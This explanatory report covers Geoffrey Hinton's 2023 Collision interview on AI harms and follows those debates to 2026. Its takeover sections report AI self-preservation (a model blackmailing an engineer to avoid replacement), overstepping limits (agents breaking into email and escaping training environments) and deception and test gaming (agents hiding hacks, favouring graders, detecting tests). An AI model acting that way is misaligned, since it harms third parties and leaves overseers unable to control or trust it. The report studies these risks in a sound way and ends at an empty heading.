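# Geoffrey Hinton at Collision 2023: AI takeover, misuse and job loss

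## The interview and its setting

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist. His research on neural networks, computer programs loosely modelled on the brain, laid much of the groundwork for today's artificial intelligence. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of the magazine The Atlantic, interviewed him on Wednesday 28 June 2023 on the main stage of Collision, a technology conference in Toronto. Hinton had announced eight weeks earlier that he had left Google, and had been warning publicly about AI since then.

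*World entering ‘period of uncertainty’ as AI makes advances* (Deschamps, 2023), a report for the news agency The Canadian Press, lists the six harms Hinton named on stage: bias and discrimination, joblessness, echo chambers, fake news, battle robots and existential risk. An echo chamber is an online setting where people meet mostly opinions like their own. "Battle robots" was Hinton's phrase for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Most of the headlines were about existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Hinton said that if AI systems become smarter than people and have goals of their own, "they may well develop the goal of taking control".

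CTV News reported hundreds of listeners, some of them on the floor because the seats had run out, and the University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves* describes the event as standing-room-only. A few hours earlier, according to Deschamps, Hinton had walked the conference floor unrecognised, wearing an N95 mask and with his name tag turned backwards.

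### Neural networks and Hinton's part in them

A neural network consists of many simple units, or nodes, each holding a number. The nodes influence one another through connections of varying strength, which Complexity Digest's *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) likens to the synapses between brain cells. The network learns a task from examples, without anyone writing out rules for it. A training procedure runs the examples through the network, compares its output with the desired output, and slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections to reduce the difference. After many adjustments, the network can handle new examples. In the 1980s, Hinton and several colleagues introduced backpropagation, which made this training practical for networks with many layers. It works backwards from the error to find which way each connection should change.

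A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. To answer a question, it predicts a word, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. People unimpressed by these systems call them autocomplete. *Six Areas of Concern from the ‘Godfather of AI’* (Hall, 2023) reports that Hinton responded to this criticism at Collision by saying that a system that is really good at predicting the next word has to understand what someone is saying.

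Hinton began working on neural networks in 1972 as a graduate student in Edinburgh, where almost everyone thought they were a waste of time, he told an interviewer for the University of Edinburgh (2024). Opinion changed in 2012, when Hinton and two students, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a network that identified objects in photographs. According to Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, Google bought the three researchers' company for $44 million in 2013. Hinton then worked at Google half-time for a decade.

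Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Yann LeCun, then at Facebook. The award citation, reprinted in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), credits the three with breakthroughs that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". In October 2024, after the Toronto interview, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) gave Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies machine learning with neural networks.

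These honours are more relevant to some of the six harms than to others. They are good reason to listen to Hinton on how networks learn and what they may come to do, but they are little evidence of expertise in labour markets or arms treaties. Hinton has conceded something similar, telling the BBC in *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* that he was an expert on the science and not on policy.

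### Public AI in June 2023

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had been public for seven months. OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March, and Google had released a rival chatbot, Bard. ChatGPT answered only in text. Hinton expected the following five years to bring multimodal models, which learn from images, video or other data as well as text. According to Engadget's *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton isn't convinced good AI will triumph* (2023), he said he would have been working on them had he stayed at Google. He said the models then available "still can't match us, but they're getting close".

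Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, and Google was rushing out products in response. Pigman (2023), in *At Toronto tech show, second thoughts emerge over AI*, reported from the conference for the news agency AFP that hundreds of companies and governments had meanwhile forbidden their staff to use ChatGPT for fear of leaking sensitive information.

Two public appeals had also shaped the debate before the interview. In March more than a thousand technology experts called for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. Hinton did not sign. He told the BBC that AI would bring more benefits than risks in the shorter term, and that if American developers stopped, China would get ahead. He did sign a later one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority; BetaKit's *AI risks* quotes it in full.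 Hinton thus wanted AI research to continue, although he thought it might end in human extinction. He saw no contradiction, because he was asking for a larger share of the effort to go into safety.

### Why Hinton left Google

Most reports from Collision gave Hinton's wish to speak freely about the dangers of AI as the only reason for his resignation from Google. He had given the same reason on Twitter on 1 May 2023, the day The New York Times published an interview with him, writing that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that he denied any wish to attack the company, which he said had "acted very responsibly".

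That account is true but incomplete. Hinton was 75, and he told the BBC that same week that it was time to retire. Thompson interviewed him again a year later. According to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Hinton said that he left for several reasons, that he had decided to retire at 75 anyway, and that the dangers of AI were "another reason". In the Edinburgh interview two weeks after that, he gave even more weight to his age, saying that he left because he was old and used the opportunity to warn about AI.

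The statements are compatible but differ in emphasis, and the difference affects how much a reader should infer from the resignation. A scientist who resigns in mid-career to sound an alarm gives up a lot, which is some evidence of how worried he is. That evidence is much weaker if he was about to retire anyway, so the case for Hinton's worry has to rest on the arguments he gave. The resignation also isn't evidence against Google, which Hinton went out of his way to praise.

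Hinton's worry was only about six months old when he sat down with Thompson at Collision. He told Thompson in 2024 that for about fifty years he had assumed that making computer models more like the brain would make them better. In early 2023, while studying how low-power analog hardware might run a language model on about 30 watts, he came to think that digital networks had an advantage no brain could have, because identical copies can pool what each learns. By March, friends who shared his fear were urging him to go public.

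### The audience and the day's politics

Collision was an annual conference, run by the company Web Summit, that brought start-up founders together with potential investors. The City of Toronto (2023) expected 2,000 start-ups and 950 investors. In *At Collision, AI optimism meets business realities*, Hemmadi and Leck (2023) report that Google's pavilion stood metres from the main stage under a sign about making AI helpful for everyone. They also met a master's student who had come mainly to hear Hinton. She was probably in a minority, since Pigman (2023), in *'Godfather of AI' urges governments to stop machine takeover*, judged that most of those present wanted to learn how to profit from the AI boom rather than hear about its dangers.

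The best-supported attendance figure is the 36,000 given by Deschamps. After the event, MaeveH (2023), in *What did you miss at Collision 2023?*, gave the organiser's count as more than 36,000 people from 118 countries, and Digital Journal's *Collision conference kicks off in Toronto* gives an exact 36,378. Pigman wrote of more than 30,000, while CTV News and the City of Toronto both put the number above 40,000. The figures above 40,000 look like forecasts that reporters repeated as fact, because the city published its figure on the opening day, when The Canadian Press (2023) was still writing that the organisers expected about 40,000. Boran, in *Hello Vancouver, goodbye Collision*, also called the attendance of 37,832 in 2024, the conference's last year, a record, which it could not have been if 40,000 people had come in 2023.

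The Ontario government used the week to announce up to $27 million for the Vector Institute, a Toronto AI research organisation. Hinton co-founded the institute and served as its chief scientific adviser. The money was for helping companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, adopt AI safely and become more competitive. It was part of a package of up to $77 million, according to the Ontario Centre of Innovation's *Ontario Supporting More Innovation in Growing Tech Sector* (2023), a release dated 28 June. Deschamps also dated the announcement to that Wednesday morning, but the Vector Institute (2023), in a notice with the same date, wrote that it happened "yesterday".

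Also on 28 June, the federal industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told the conference that Canada was "ahead of the curve" on AI, and ahead even of the European Union, which he said would probably have nothing in place until 2026. He was promoting Bill C-27, which combined privacy law reform with a new Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. According to Deschamps, the AI provisions would have banned "reckless and malicious" uses, set up oversight by a commissioner and the minister, and imposed financial penalties.

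Canada's bill, C-27, never became law. The government tabled the bill, which contained the AI act, in June 2022 (Attard-Frost, 2025, *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*), and a House of Commons committee was still reviewing it clause by clause two and a half years later. The prorogation of Parliament on 6 January 2025 ended the session and all unfinished bills, including C-27 (DLA Piper, 2025, *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again*). By that June, Canada had a minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, who was in Toronto talking about the country's AI economy (Government of Canada, 2025).

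### Sorting the six harms

According to the University of Toronto, Hinton told the audience that to limit AI's harms, people need to distinguish between its risks. His own list makes this harder because it mixes an outcome (existential risk), a machine (battle robots) and a defect (bias). It helps to ask whether each harm requires an AI with goals, and whether it requires a person who intends harm.

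Two terms are central to this report. A *takeover* is AI systems gaining control over people in pursuit of the systems' own goals. *Misuse* is harm that people deliberately cause with AI, whether or not the AI has goals of its own.

Only existential risk, as Hinton described it on stage, requires an AI with goals. He described systems much smarter than people and able to manipulate them, which would come to seek control because control helps with achieving almost anything else. Such systems would be superintelligent, meaning much more capable than the best humans in practically every field. At Collision, Hinton used "existential risk" to mean takeover by such systems, but the term is broader. A person could in principle use an obedient AI to cause an equally large catastrophe, and the statement on extinction that Hinton had signed does not specify a mechanism.

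Battle robots belong under misuse. Hinton said that they would be frightening even without superintelligence or intentions of their own, and The Debrief's *I don't really understand why they can do it* gives the reason: rich countries would find it easier to invade poor ones if no dead soldiers came home. The harm he had in mind starts with a government that wants to invade. (The same weapon might also kill the wrong people through a fault, which would be an accident.)

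Hinton also presented fake news as misuse. He compared it with counterfeit money, which is illegal to pass on knowingly, so the comparison works only for deliberate deception. Language models also produce falsehoods that nobody intended, and a law modelled on those against counterfeiting would not cover them. In the organiser's round-up of the conference, MaeveH noted that the technology site CNET had used AI to write whole articles, some of which contained mistakes.

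AI can cause bias and joblessness even if it has no goals of its own and nobody means harm. A model trained on skewed data gives skewed answers even if its makers don't want it to. An employer may replace writers with a chatbot only to save money, and the writers lose their jobs even if the chatbot does exactly what the employer asks.

Echo chambers are harder to classify. Hinton blamed large companies that show people whatever makes them indignant, because indignant people click. The companies want revenue and divide the public as a by-product, so the harm resembles job loss more than propaganda. But building a chatbot to spread extreme opinions, a possibility that Hall's report includes, is misuse.

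Under this classification, five of Hinton's six harms can happen without an AI having any goals. He explained in the Edinburgh interview that he spent so much time on the remaining one, the existential threat, because people already recognised the other threats, while many dismissed this one as science fiction.

Misuse can also lead to takeover. When the BBC asked in May 2023 what "bad actors" might do with AI, Hinton imagined a ruler such as Vladimir Putin giving robots the ability to create their own subgoals, which are goals pursued because they help achieve another goal. The robots might then adopt the subgoal of getting more power. In that case, they would no longer be serving the bad intentions of the ruler who gave them this ability.

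## Why Hinton thought AI might take control

Hinton's robots with the subgoal of getting more power began with a ruler who meant harm. The argument he made on stage in Toronto needs no such ruler. It has four premises:

1. AI systems become smarter than people, which Hinton called "quite likely".
2. They have goals of their own, which he also called "quite likely".
3. Control helps with almost any other goal, so they "may well develop the goal of taking control".
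4. People may then be unable to stop them.

CTV News and Deschamps both report these hedges. The University of Toronto prints only the first "quite likely", and Hall has "thoughts of their own" where the others have "goals". Hinton thought the first two premises were probable and the third was a serious possibility, so he was not predicting a takeover.

### Becoming smarter than people

Hinton gave a fuller version of his reply about autocomplete in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, a New Yorker profile (Rothman, 2023). He said that training a network to be "really good" at predicting the next word means "forcing it to understand". This depends heavily on how good the network is, because a mediocre predictor can simply use patterns in which words tend to follow which. The argument can't show that a particular model has got beyond that stage.

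Hinton's evidence about GPT-4 was a house-painting puzzle, which he typed in on camera for CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise* (2023). The rooms in a house are white, blue or yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. What should the owner do if they want all the rooms to be white in two years?

The white rooms don't need repainting, and neither do the yellow ones, which will turn white within a year. Nothing in the puzzle makes blue paint fade, so the owner has to repaint the blue rooms. The owner can use white or yellow, because yellow paint applied today will turn white with a year to spare.

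GPT-4 didn't always give the same answer. According to Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, a machine transcript of a talk Hinton gave in May 2023, it told him to paint the blue rooms yellow. At Collision, he said it had advised him to paint them white, because blue won't fade to white: "It knew what I should do and it knew why." The answer reported on CBS that October included a warning that repainting the yellow rooms would waste resources and might leave the colour slightly off.

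The yellow answer is the strangest and perhaps the best evidence of reasoning. A program that had merely linked white rooms with white paint would not have produced it, although a muddled guess might have. One puzzle that Hinton devised himself is thin evidence, and he concluded only that the models "can do little bits of reasoning". In the May talk he put them at an IQ of 80 or 90.

Others thought even that was too generous. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023), a position paper posted six weeks after Collision, granted that GPT-4 was much better than its predecessor but used 21 problems to argue that it could not reason. The dispute continued in July 2025, when Thompson asked Hinton about a paper from Apple in which reasoning models failed as puzzles got harder. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton answered that a person who gives up on a very hard problem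 may be bad at reasoning but can still reason.

AI's mathematical results of 2026 leave little doubt that later models can reason, though they can't show what GPT-4 was able to do in 2023. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), which maintain software that checks every step of a proof, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Hinton had told CBS in 2023 that AI might well reason better than people in five years, and in mathematics it took about three.

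Proofs are unusually easy to check, however, and being generally smarter than people takes more than mathematics. Hinton made a broader claim when Thompson asked him whether people could do anything that a future model could not. CTV News reports his answer as an unqualified "No", while marie's *Godfather of AI*, the organiser's report, adds that the model would also need training on vision and on "picking things up and so on". Hinton reasoned that people are machines too, "just a big neural net", so an artificial net should be able to do whatever they do.

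That argument is about what is possible, and it sets no date. Rothman writes that for decades Hinton thought neural networks might produce results in a century. The argument also shows only that machines could equal people. To argue that they could surpass people, Hinton turned to the way digital networks share what they learn, which he explained in the May 2023 talk and again to Thompson in 2024.

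Developers make many identical copies of a network and give each copy a different part of the data. Each copy calculates how its connections should change to fit its part, and every copy then applies the average of all the changes, so they all learn from all the data. People can't share what they learn this way because no two brains have the same wiring, so they have to put what they know into sentences. Hinton estimated in 2025 that a sentence carries about 100 bits, whereas networks with a trillion connections can share trillions of bits at a time. By those figures, sharing a trillion bits would take people ten billion sentences.

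A bit of a network's update is probably much less useful than a bit of a well-chosen sentence, so the comparison overstates the difference. It also explains chatbots' wide knowledge better than it explains why they should think well. Even so, the first premise looks more plausible now than in June 2023. Superintelligence has not arrived, but Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reports that Hinton thinks AI is close to being able to develop its own successors without human help.

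### Goals, subgoals and control

Hinton used "goals of their own" to mean subgoals that AI systems work out for themselves from the goals people give them. In the May 2023 talk he said that evolution had given people built-in goals, such as eating and avoiding injury, and that AI systems lack these because they did not evolve.

In 2025, Hinton gave the example of travelling from Switzerland to North America, where getting to an airport is a subgoal. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks instead of just answering questions, has to be able to form subgoals like this, or its user would have to spell out every step.

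Hinton expected agents to come to seek control whatever their task, because control is useful for nearly everything, whereas getting to an airport is useful only to people who want to fly. He said the same of survival, since an agent can't finish its work if someone has switched it off. The idea predates his worry. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this "instrumental convergence" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

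But an agent need not seek everything that would help it. Owning an airline would help with booking flights, but an agent that wants one ticket does better to buy it. Taking control takes effort and resources, and may fail. It becomes attractive when the goal is large or open-ended and the agent plans far ahead, but even then the agent's training may have made it unwilling. Hinton's phrase "may well" is consistent with these exceptions.

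Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, rejected this step. He told Rothman that the wish to dominate "has nothing to do with intelligence" and comes from testosterone. In June 2023, Digital Trends reported, he told the BBC that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a projection of human nature on machines". These objections would be a good answer to a claim that machines are ambitious by nature. Hinton partly invited them at Collision by mentioning people's built-in urge to get control, but he went on to say that AI would be able to "derive" the same aim from the fact that control is useful, an argument that doesn't depend on AI having hormones.

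LeCun also told Rothman that it would be "relatively easy" to design AI systems whose objectives fit with people's. This is a much better objection because, if he is right, an agent could recognize that control would be useful and still not seek it.

Hinton's answer depends on the difference between knowing what people want and caring about it. He doesn't expect a superintelligent system to misread its instructions. When Thompson joked in 2024 that an AI told to get him to the airport might tie him up and throw him in a car, Hinton replied, according to Digital Watch, that a very intelligent system should be able to avoid such obvious mistakes. In September 2026 he made the same point about an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports him as saying that a moderately intelligent AI might decide to get rid of people, while a really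 smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better.

A system may understand an instruction and still not do what we want, because "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things, as Hinton said in a lecture that November (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He thought even a benevolent AI might take control simply because it could then get more done. In 2024 he had imagined such a system, one that gives people what they ask for but leaves them no control. He added that people would be finished if it ever became slightly more interested in itself than in them.

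### What tests of AI goals have found

When Thompson asked Hinton in 2025 what worried him most about existing models, Hinton named one that had decided "to blackmail the engineer who was going to turn it off". This happened in an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave a model access to the email of a fictional company. The emails showed that a fictional engineer planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In many runs the model threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had written the story so that the model had few other ways to avoid replacement.

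Hinton explained the result in two ways. He said the model had picked up blackmail from text on the internet, and that it wanted to stay on because it had goals to achieve. A model that imitates stories about desperate machines is dangerous if someone puts it in such a story, but one that works out that it must survive to finish its task could behave the same way in situations nobody has written about. Only the second explanation supports Hinton's third premise.

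A contrived test can show that a model is capable of a behaviour and help researchers find out what triggers it, but it gives little evidence of how often the behaviour will occur in ordinary use. A model may also detect that it is being tested and act differently.

Other tests have looked at whether training itself produces goals that nobody chose. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a study by the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared snapshots of one model from different points in its training. The researchers led each snapshot to believe that the grader scoring its work would reward something different from what its users or developers wanted. The later the snapshot, the more it favoured the grader. This is far from seeking control of the world, but it counts against LeCun's "relatively easy".

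Events outside such experiments are harder to dismiss as staged. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Ma, Hinton noted that the agents were told to find a way to exploit a software flaw, and that they worked out for themselves how to cooperate and hide what they had done from the researchers. In September OpenAI disclosed more hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards.

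Field reports a similar case from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside Hinton that November. During an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent invented a user to vouch for the code and broke into the maintainer's email.

Nobody had scripted these deceptions, so they are better evidence that agents form harmful subgoals of their own than the blackmail test is. But both cases began with an assigned task, and neither report describes an agent gathering power beyond what the task required. The cases support what Hinton said about subgoals, but they don't show that agents will try to take control of everything.

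### Whether people could stop it

When CBS asked Hinton about simply switching the machine off, he answered that such systems would be able to talk people out of it, having learned from every novel ever written and everything by Machiavelli. In the May 2023 talk he compared people to a two-year-old whose parent offers a choice of peas or cauliflower, and who doesn't realise they can refuse both. In November 2026 he compared them to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". Hinton added that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one.

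These comparisons leave out some advantages that AI developers have over a five-year-old in charge of an adult. Developers can design an AI, test many copies of it and decide what it can access. But OpenAI's agents, which were not superintelligent, still got out of training environments that were supposed to be secure.

People may also be unwilling to use the switch. When Rothman asked why the world didn't just unplug AI, Hinton replied that it wouldn't, because AI is so useful and countries compete with one another. Destroying a computer also wouldn't destroy the AI running on it if someone had stored its connection strengths and could load them onto another machine.

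LeCun's alternative, as Deschamps summarises it, was that good AI will outpower any AI with bad intentions. Deschamps quotes Hinton as saying at Collision that he was "not convinced" that a good AI trying to stop a bad one "can get control". CTV News instead reports him doubting that good AI trying to stop bad AI from getting control "will win". The good AI has to take control itself only in Deschamps's version.

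"Bad AI" can mean AI that bad people use or AI that has bad goals, and LeCun's reply works much better against the first kind. If criminals have an obedient AI and the police have a stronger one, the police have a good chance. But if the AI itself has bad goals, the defenders first need a powerful system whose goals they can trust, and nobody knows how to make one reliably. Anyone who did know could use the same method to prevent many of the bad systems.

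By July 2025 Hinton had moved some way towards LeCun's plan and saw powerful, benevolent AI as the defence to aim for. He told Thompson that he wanted international research institutes to work out how to make the most powerful AI systems benevolent, so that they could control malevolent ones "because we won't be able to". This was a hope for what research would achieve, so it doesn't contradict his doubt of 2023. Hinton thought building this defence would take a research programme that barely existed, whereas LeCun expected it to be fairly easy.

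### Putting numbers on it

A takeover in the way Hinton described requires all four steps, so their probabilities multiply. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, for example how likely AI is to have goals of its own if it is smarter than people. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Step, given the ones before it | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
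| AI becomes smarter than people | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| It has goals of its own | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| It seeks control | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| People fail to stop it | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| All four | 3% | 16% | 40% |

Any of these columns could be a fair reading of "quite likely" and "may well", but the highest result is about twelve times the lowest because small differences at each step multiply. In the middle column, two steps are "quite likely" and two are even bets, which gives a 16% chance of a takeover. That means it probably won't happen, but 16% would still be an appalling risk.

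Hinton didn't get his own figure this way. In July 2025 Thompson suggested that Hinton put the risk of a catastrophe for humanity at about 20% in the next 20 years, and Hinton answered "More or less, yes". He added that such numbers were "all just gut feelings" and that there was no really good way to estimate them. His figure covers 20 years, while the table has no time limit, and a catastrophe could happen in ways other than these four steps. His figure is close to the one in the middle column by coincidence, which isn't evidence for either number.

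He was vaguer in November 2026, when he told Kennedy there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity. Christiano was more specific and more alarmed that month, and saw a high risk of takeover within three years. Neither is reported to have given a calculation.

### Ninety-nine to one

As a remedy, Hinton said at Collision that AI's developers should "do empirical work into how it goes wrong, how it tries to get control" before it is smarter than people. In marie's report he adds "whether it tries to get control", so he was treating his third premise as something to test. The timing matters because researchers can still study and correct a system that is weaker than they are. However, a weaker system may not behave like its successors.

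He thought far too little effort was going into preventing a takeover compared with improving AI. "Right now, there's 99 very smart people trying to make (AI) better," he said, and one trying to work out how to stop it from taking over. The reports give no source for the ratio, which is best read as an illustration. In U of T News' *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, he makes the same complaint without a number. Anyone making a real count would first have to decide which group each researcher belongs to. Christiano, for example, helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers. The technique was meant to make AI safer, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell.

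Hinton has asked more of governments over time. In Toronto he said the government "could maybe encourage" big companies to put comparable resources into safety. A year later he told Thompson that governments should insist on it if they could, just as they can make an oil company pay for cleaning up its waste. In September 2026, after privately briefing US senators, he called for independent evaluators to test models. He said the senators had responded well to a comparison with how the government checks the safety of medicines.

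Some of the work Hinton asked for in 2023 is now being done. Britain's AI Security Institute tests how agents go wrong, and Apollo Research studies how training shapes what models pursue. OpenAI and SpaceX have backed Anthropic's call to slow development of the most advanced models, which Hinton considers better than nothing but not enough. A June 2026 US executive order sets up an officially voluntary framework for the government to see top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Hinton told Kennedy in November that people were still "not putting nearly enough effort" into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligent AI.

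## Harm without a takeover: misuse, bias and lost jobs

Hinton's other five harms don't have to wait for superintelligence. Bias and echo chambers were already familiar problems when he spoke in Toronto.

### Battle robots

Hinton feared that robots would make invasions easier for rich countries by sparing their soldiers. According to Engadget, he thought companies and armies might "love" a war whose casualties were replaceable machines. He didn't see how anyone could stop defence departments from building such robots.

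But robots can also help defenders. Ukraine was defending itself against a much larger neighbour when its digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called fully autonomous killer drones "a logical and inevitable next step", according to CTV News. Drones that a poorer country can afford may make invading it more expensive. Hinton's argument is strongest when only the invader has robots.

His remedy was a treaty like the Geneva Conventions, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians. He wanted it soon, but expected society to control the robots only after seeing "just how awful" they were. The present Conventions also came after the harm was done, in 1949, following the Second World War. A ban would also be hard to verify, because a software change may be enough to let a drone attack without a human decision.

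Governments had been discussing such weapons for ten years when Hinton spoke, and they still are. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Any one country can block a decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the latest round ended in Geneva on 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on rules. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding, and activists blamed Russia and the United States.

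Activists also say drones that can strike targets on their own have already been used in war, though not widely. Hinton was right to expect no early treaty, but it is still unknown whether a catastrophe would produce one.

### Fake news

Hinton's comparison of fake news with counterfeit money covered watermarks as well as criminal law. Arab News reports that he hoped AI-generated content would carry marks like the watermarks that help people recognise real notes. He wanted to "mark everything that is fake as fake" but didn't know whether this was technically possible.

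The comparison has a flaw, because central banks put watermarks on their own genuine notes, and a forger has no reason to mark a forgery as fake. AI companies can build marks into their models' output, but a propagandist can use a model that adds none or try to remove the mark afterwards.

By May 2024 Hinton had reversed his approach. He told Thompson, according to Digital Watch, that it is easier to check whether a video is real than whether it is fake. A campaign video could open with a QR code leading to the campaign's website, and a viewer who found the same video there would know that the campaign had released it. He credited the idea to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The method would work for official advertisements but not for a recording that embarrasses a candidate, which the campaign wouldn't post even if it were real.

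Hinton also wanted billionaires to pay for convincing fake advertisements, shown a month or so before an election, that end with a statement that they are fake. He compared this to a vaccine. He said the advertisements would make people "suspicious of more or less everything", which he considered useful when many fakes are circulating. But the same suspicion would help a politician dismiss a genuine recording.

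European Union lawmakers were still negotiating their AI Act when Hinton spoke. Article 50 of the final law requires developers to mark AI-generated output so that machines can detect it, and requires people who use AI to make deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) to disclose that they did so. The developers' marks need to be reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", which allows for Hinton's doubt.

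### Echo chambers

Hinton blamed echo chambers on companies that get clicks by showing people material that makes them indignant. Hall quotes him saying the material gets "more and more extreme". He also imagined competing companies feeding opposite views into their models and producing "warring echo chambers".

He told the audience it was an open question whether AI would make this better or worse. Engadget reports that he thought a large language model might even end echo chambers, but that he considered changes in company policy particularly important. This fits his diagnosis, since a company that still wanted clicks would only use a better model to more efficiently find content that makes people indignant.

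The main objection is that what people see may change their opinions less than Hinton supposed. A month after Collision, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) published *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. During the 2020 US election, they had cut content from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of some 23,000 Facebook users. The users saw less uncivil language, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. However, an experiment lasting a few months can't rule out an effect that builds up over years, and this one involved feeds, not chatbots.

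Chatbots have since moved closer to the business model that Hinton blamed. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertising in ChatGPT. It also promised not to optimise for the time people spend using ChatGPT. If OpenAI keeps that promise, it is the kind of company policy Hinton had in mind.

### Bias

Hinton called bias "relatively easy to fix" compared with the other harms. *Existential risk of AI is 'not just science fiction'* (Hemmadi, 2023) reports that Hinton's target was a system "significantly less biased than what it's replacing", not a completely unbiased one.

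In 2024 he explained how this could work for mortgages. A system trained on old white men's past decisions about young black women will probably pick up their bias. But developers can freeze its connection strengths so it stops changing, then measure and reduce the bias. People are harder to examine because they behave differently when they know someone is watching. Hinton called this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker whose diesel engines detected emissions tests.

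Language models can show the Volkswagen effect too, because a model can recognise a test even when its weights are frozen. This hardly matters for a program that only scores mortgage forms, but it matters for a chatbot that can reason about why someone is asking a question.

"Less biased" also depends on the measure. In this invented example, a bank considers 100 applicants from each of two groups:

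| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 40 |
| Would repay, and get a loan | 72 | 36 |
| Would default | 20 | 60 |
| Would default, but get a loan | 8 | 4 |

The system approves 90% of the people in each group who would repay, and 90% of those it approves in each group do repay, so it treats the groups equally by those two measures. But it also lends to 40% of the people in group A who would default and only 7% of those in group B. An imperfect system can't equalise all three measures as long as the groups repay at different rates. Someone has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most, because better engineering doesn't settle that.

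Critics can also object that a biased model may affect customers of every bank that buys it, while a prejudiced loan officer affects those of only one branch. Hinton's test of comparing a system with its predecessor doesn't help much with systems such as ChatGPT, which replaced nothing that could serve as a baseline. In one case CTV News describes, a user got ChatGPT in December 2022 to write code under which only white or Asian men would make good scientists.

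According to Hemmadi, other AI experts had criticised Hinton for overshadowing warnings about bias. Hinton conceded in 2024 that being "an old white male" might be part of why he worried less about it. His remedy is still a good one for decisions such as lending, provided someone makes the bank carry it out. The EU's AI Act will require bias checks in high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. However, an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

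### Whether new jobs will replace the old ones

Economists often respond to warnings about machines and jobs by pointing out that workers have found new jobs before. When machines took over most farm work, for example, people found work in factories and offices. Hinton answered that past recoveries don't show what will happen this time, because the situation is new.

The reports differ on what he considered new. In Web Summit's *Godfather of AI on surviving the AI revolution*, he says that chatbots replacing people who produce text has "never happened before". In Hall's report, he says this about superintelligence. The first version is weaker, because machines have replaced intellectual work before. "Computer" was once a job title, and spreadsheets took over much of clerks' arithmetic.

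The argument about job loss is harder to answer when it concerns superintelligence. People who lost work to earlier machines could move to work that those machines couldn't do, but a machine that can do everything a person can do could take the new jobs too.

Because of comparative advantage, people might keep some jobs that AI could do better, as long as AI had more valuable things to do. For example, a lawyer who types faster than her assistant does better to leave the typing to him, because her time is worth more in court. But those jobs might not pay enough to live on. If AI could do the typing for a dollar an hour, few employers would pay a person much more.

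In 2023 Hinton said only that he was "not sure" how economists could "confidently predict" that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. He later became more definite. Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*, reports that he told the Financial Times that AI would "create massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits". He told Bloomberg that the technology companies' investments couldn't pay off unless AI replaced human labour. That remark is evidence of what he thinks the companies are betting on, but they could lose the bet, or they might make their money by selling tools to people who keep their jobs.

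### Tasks, jobs and the pace of change

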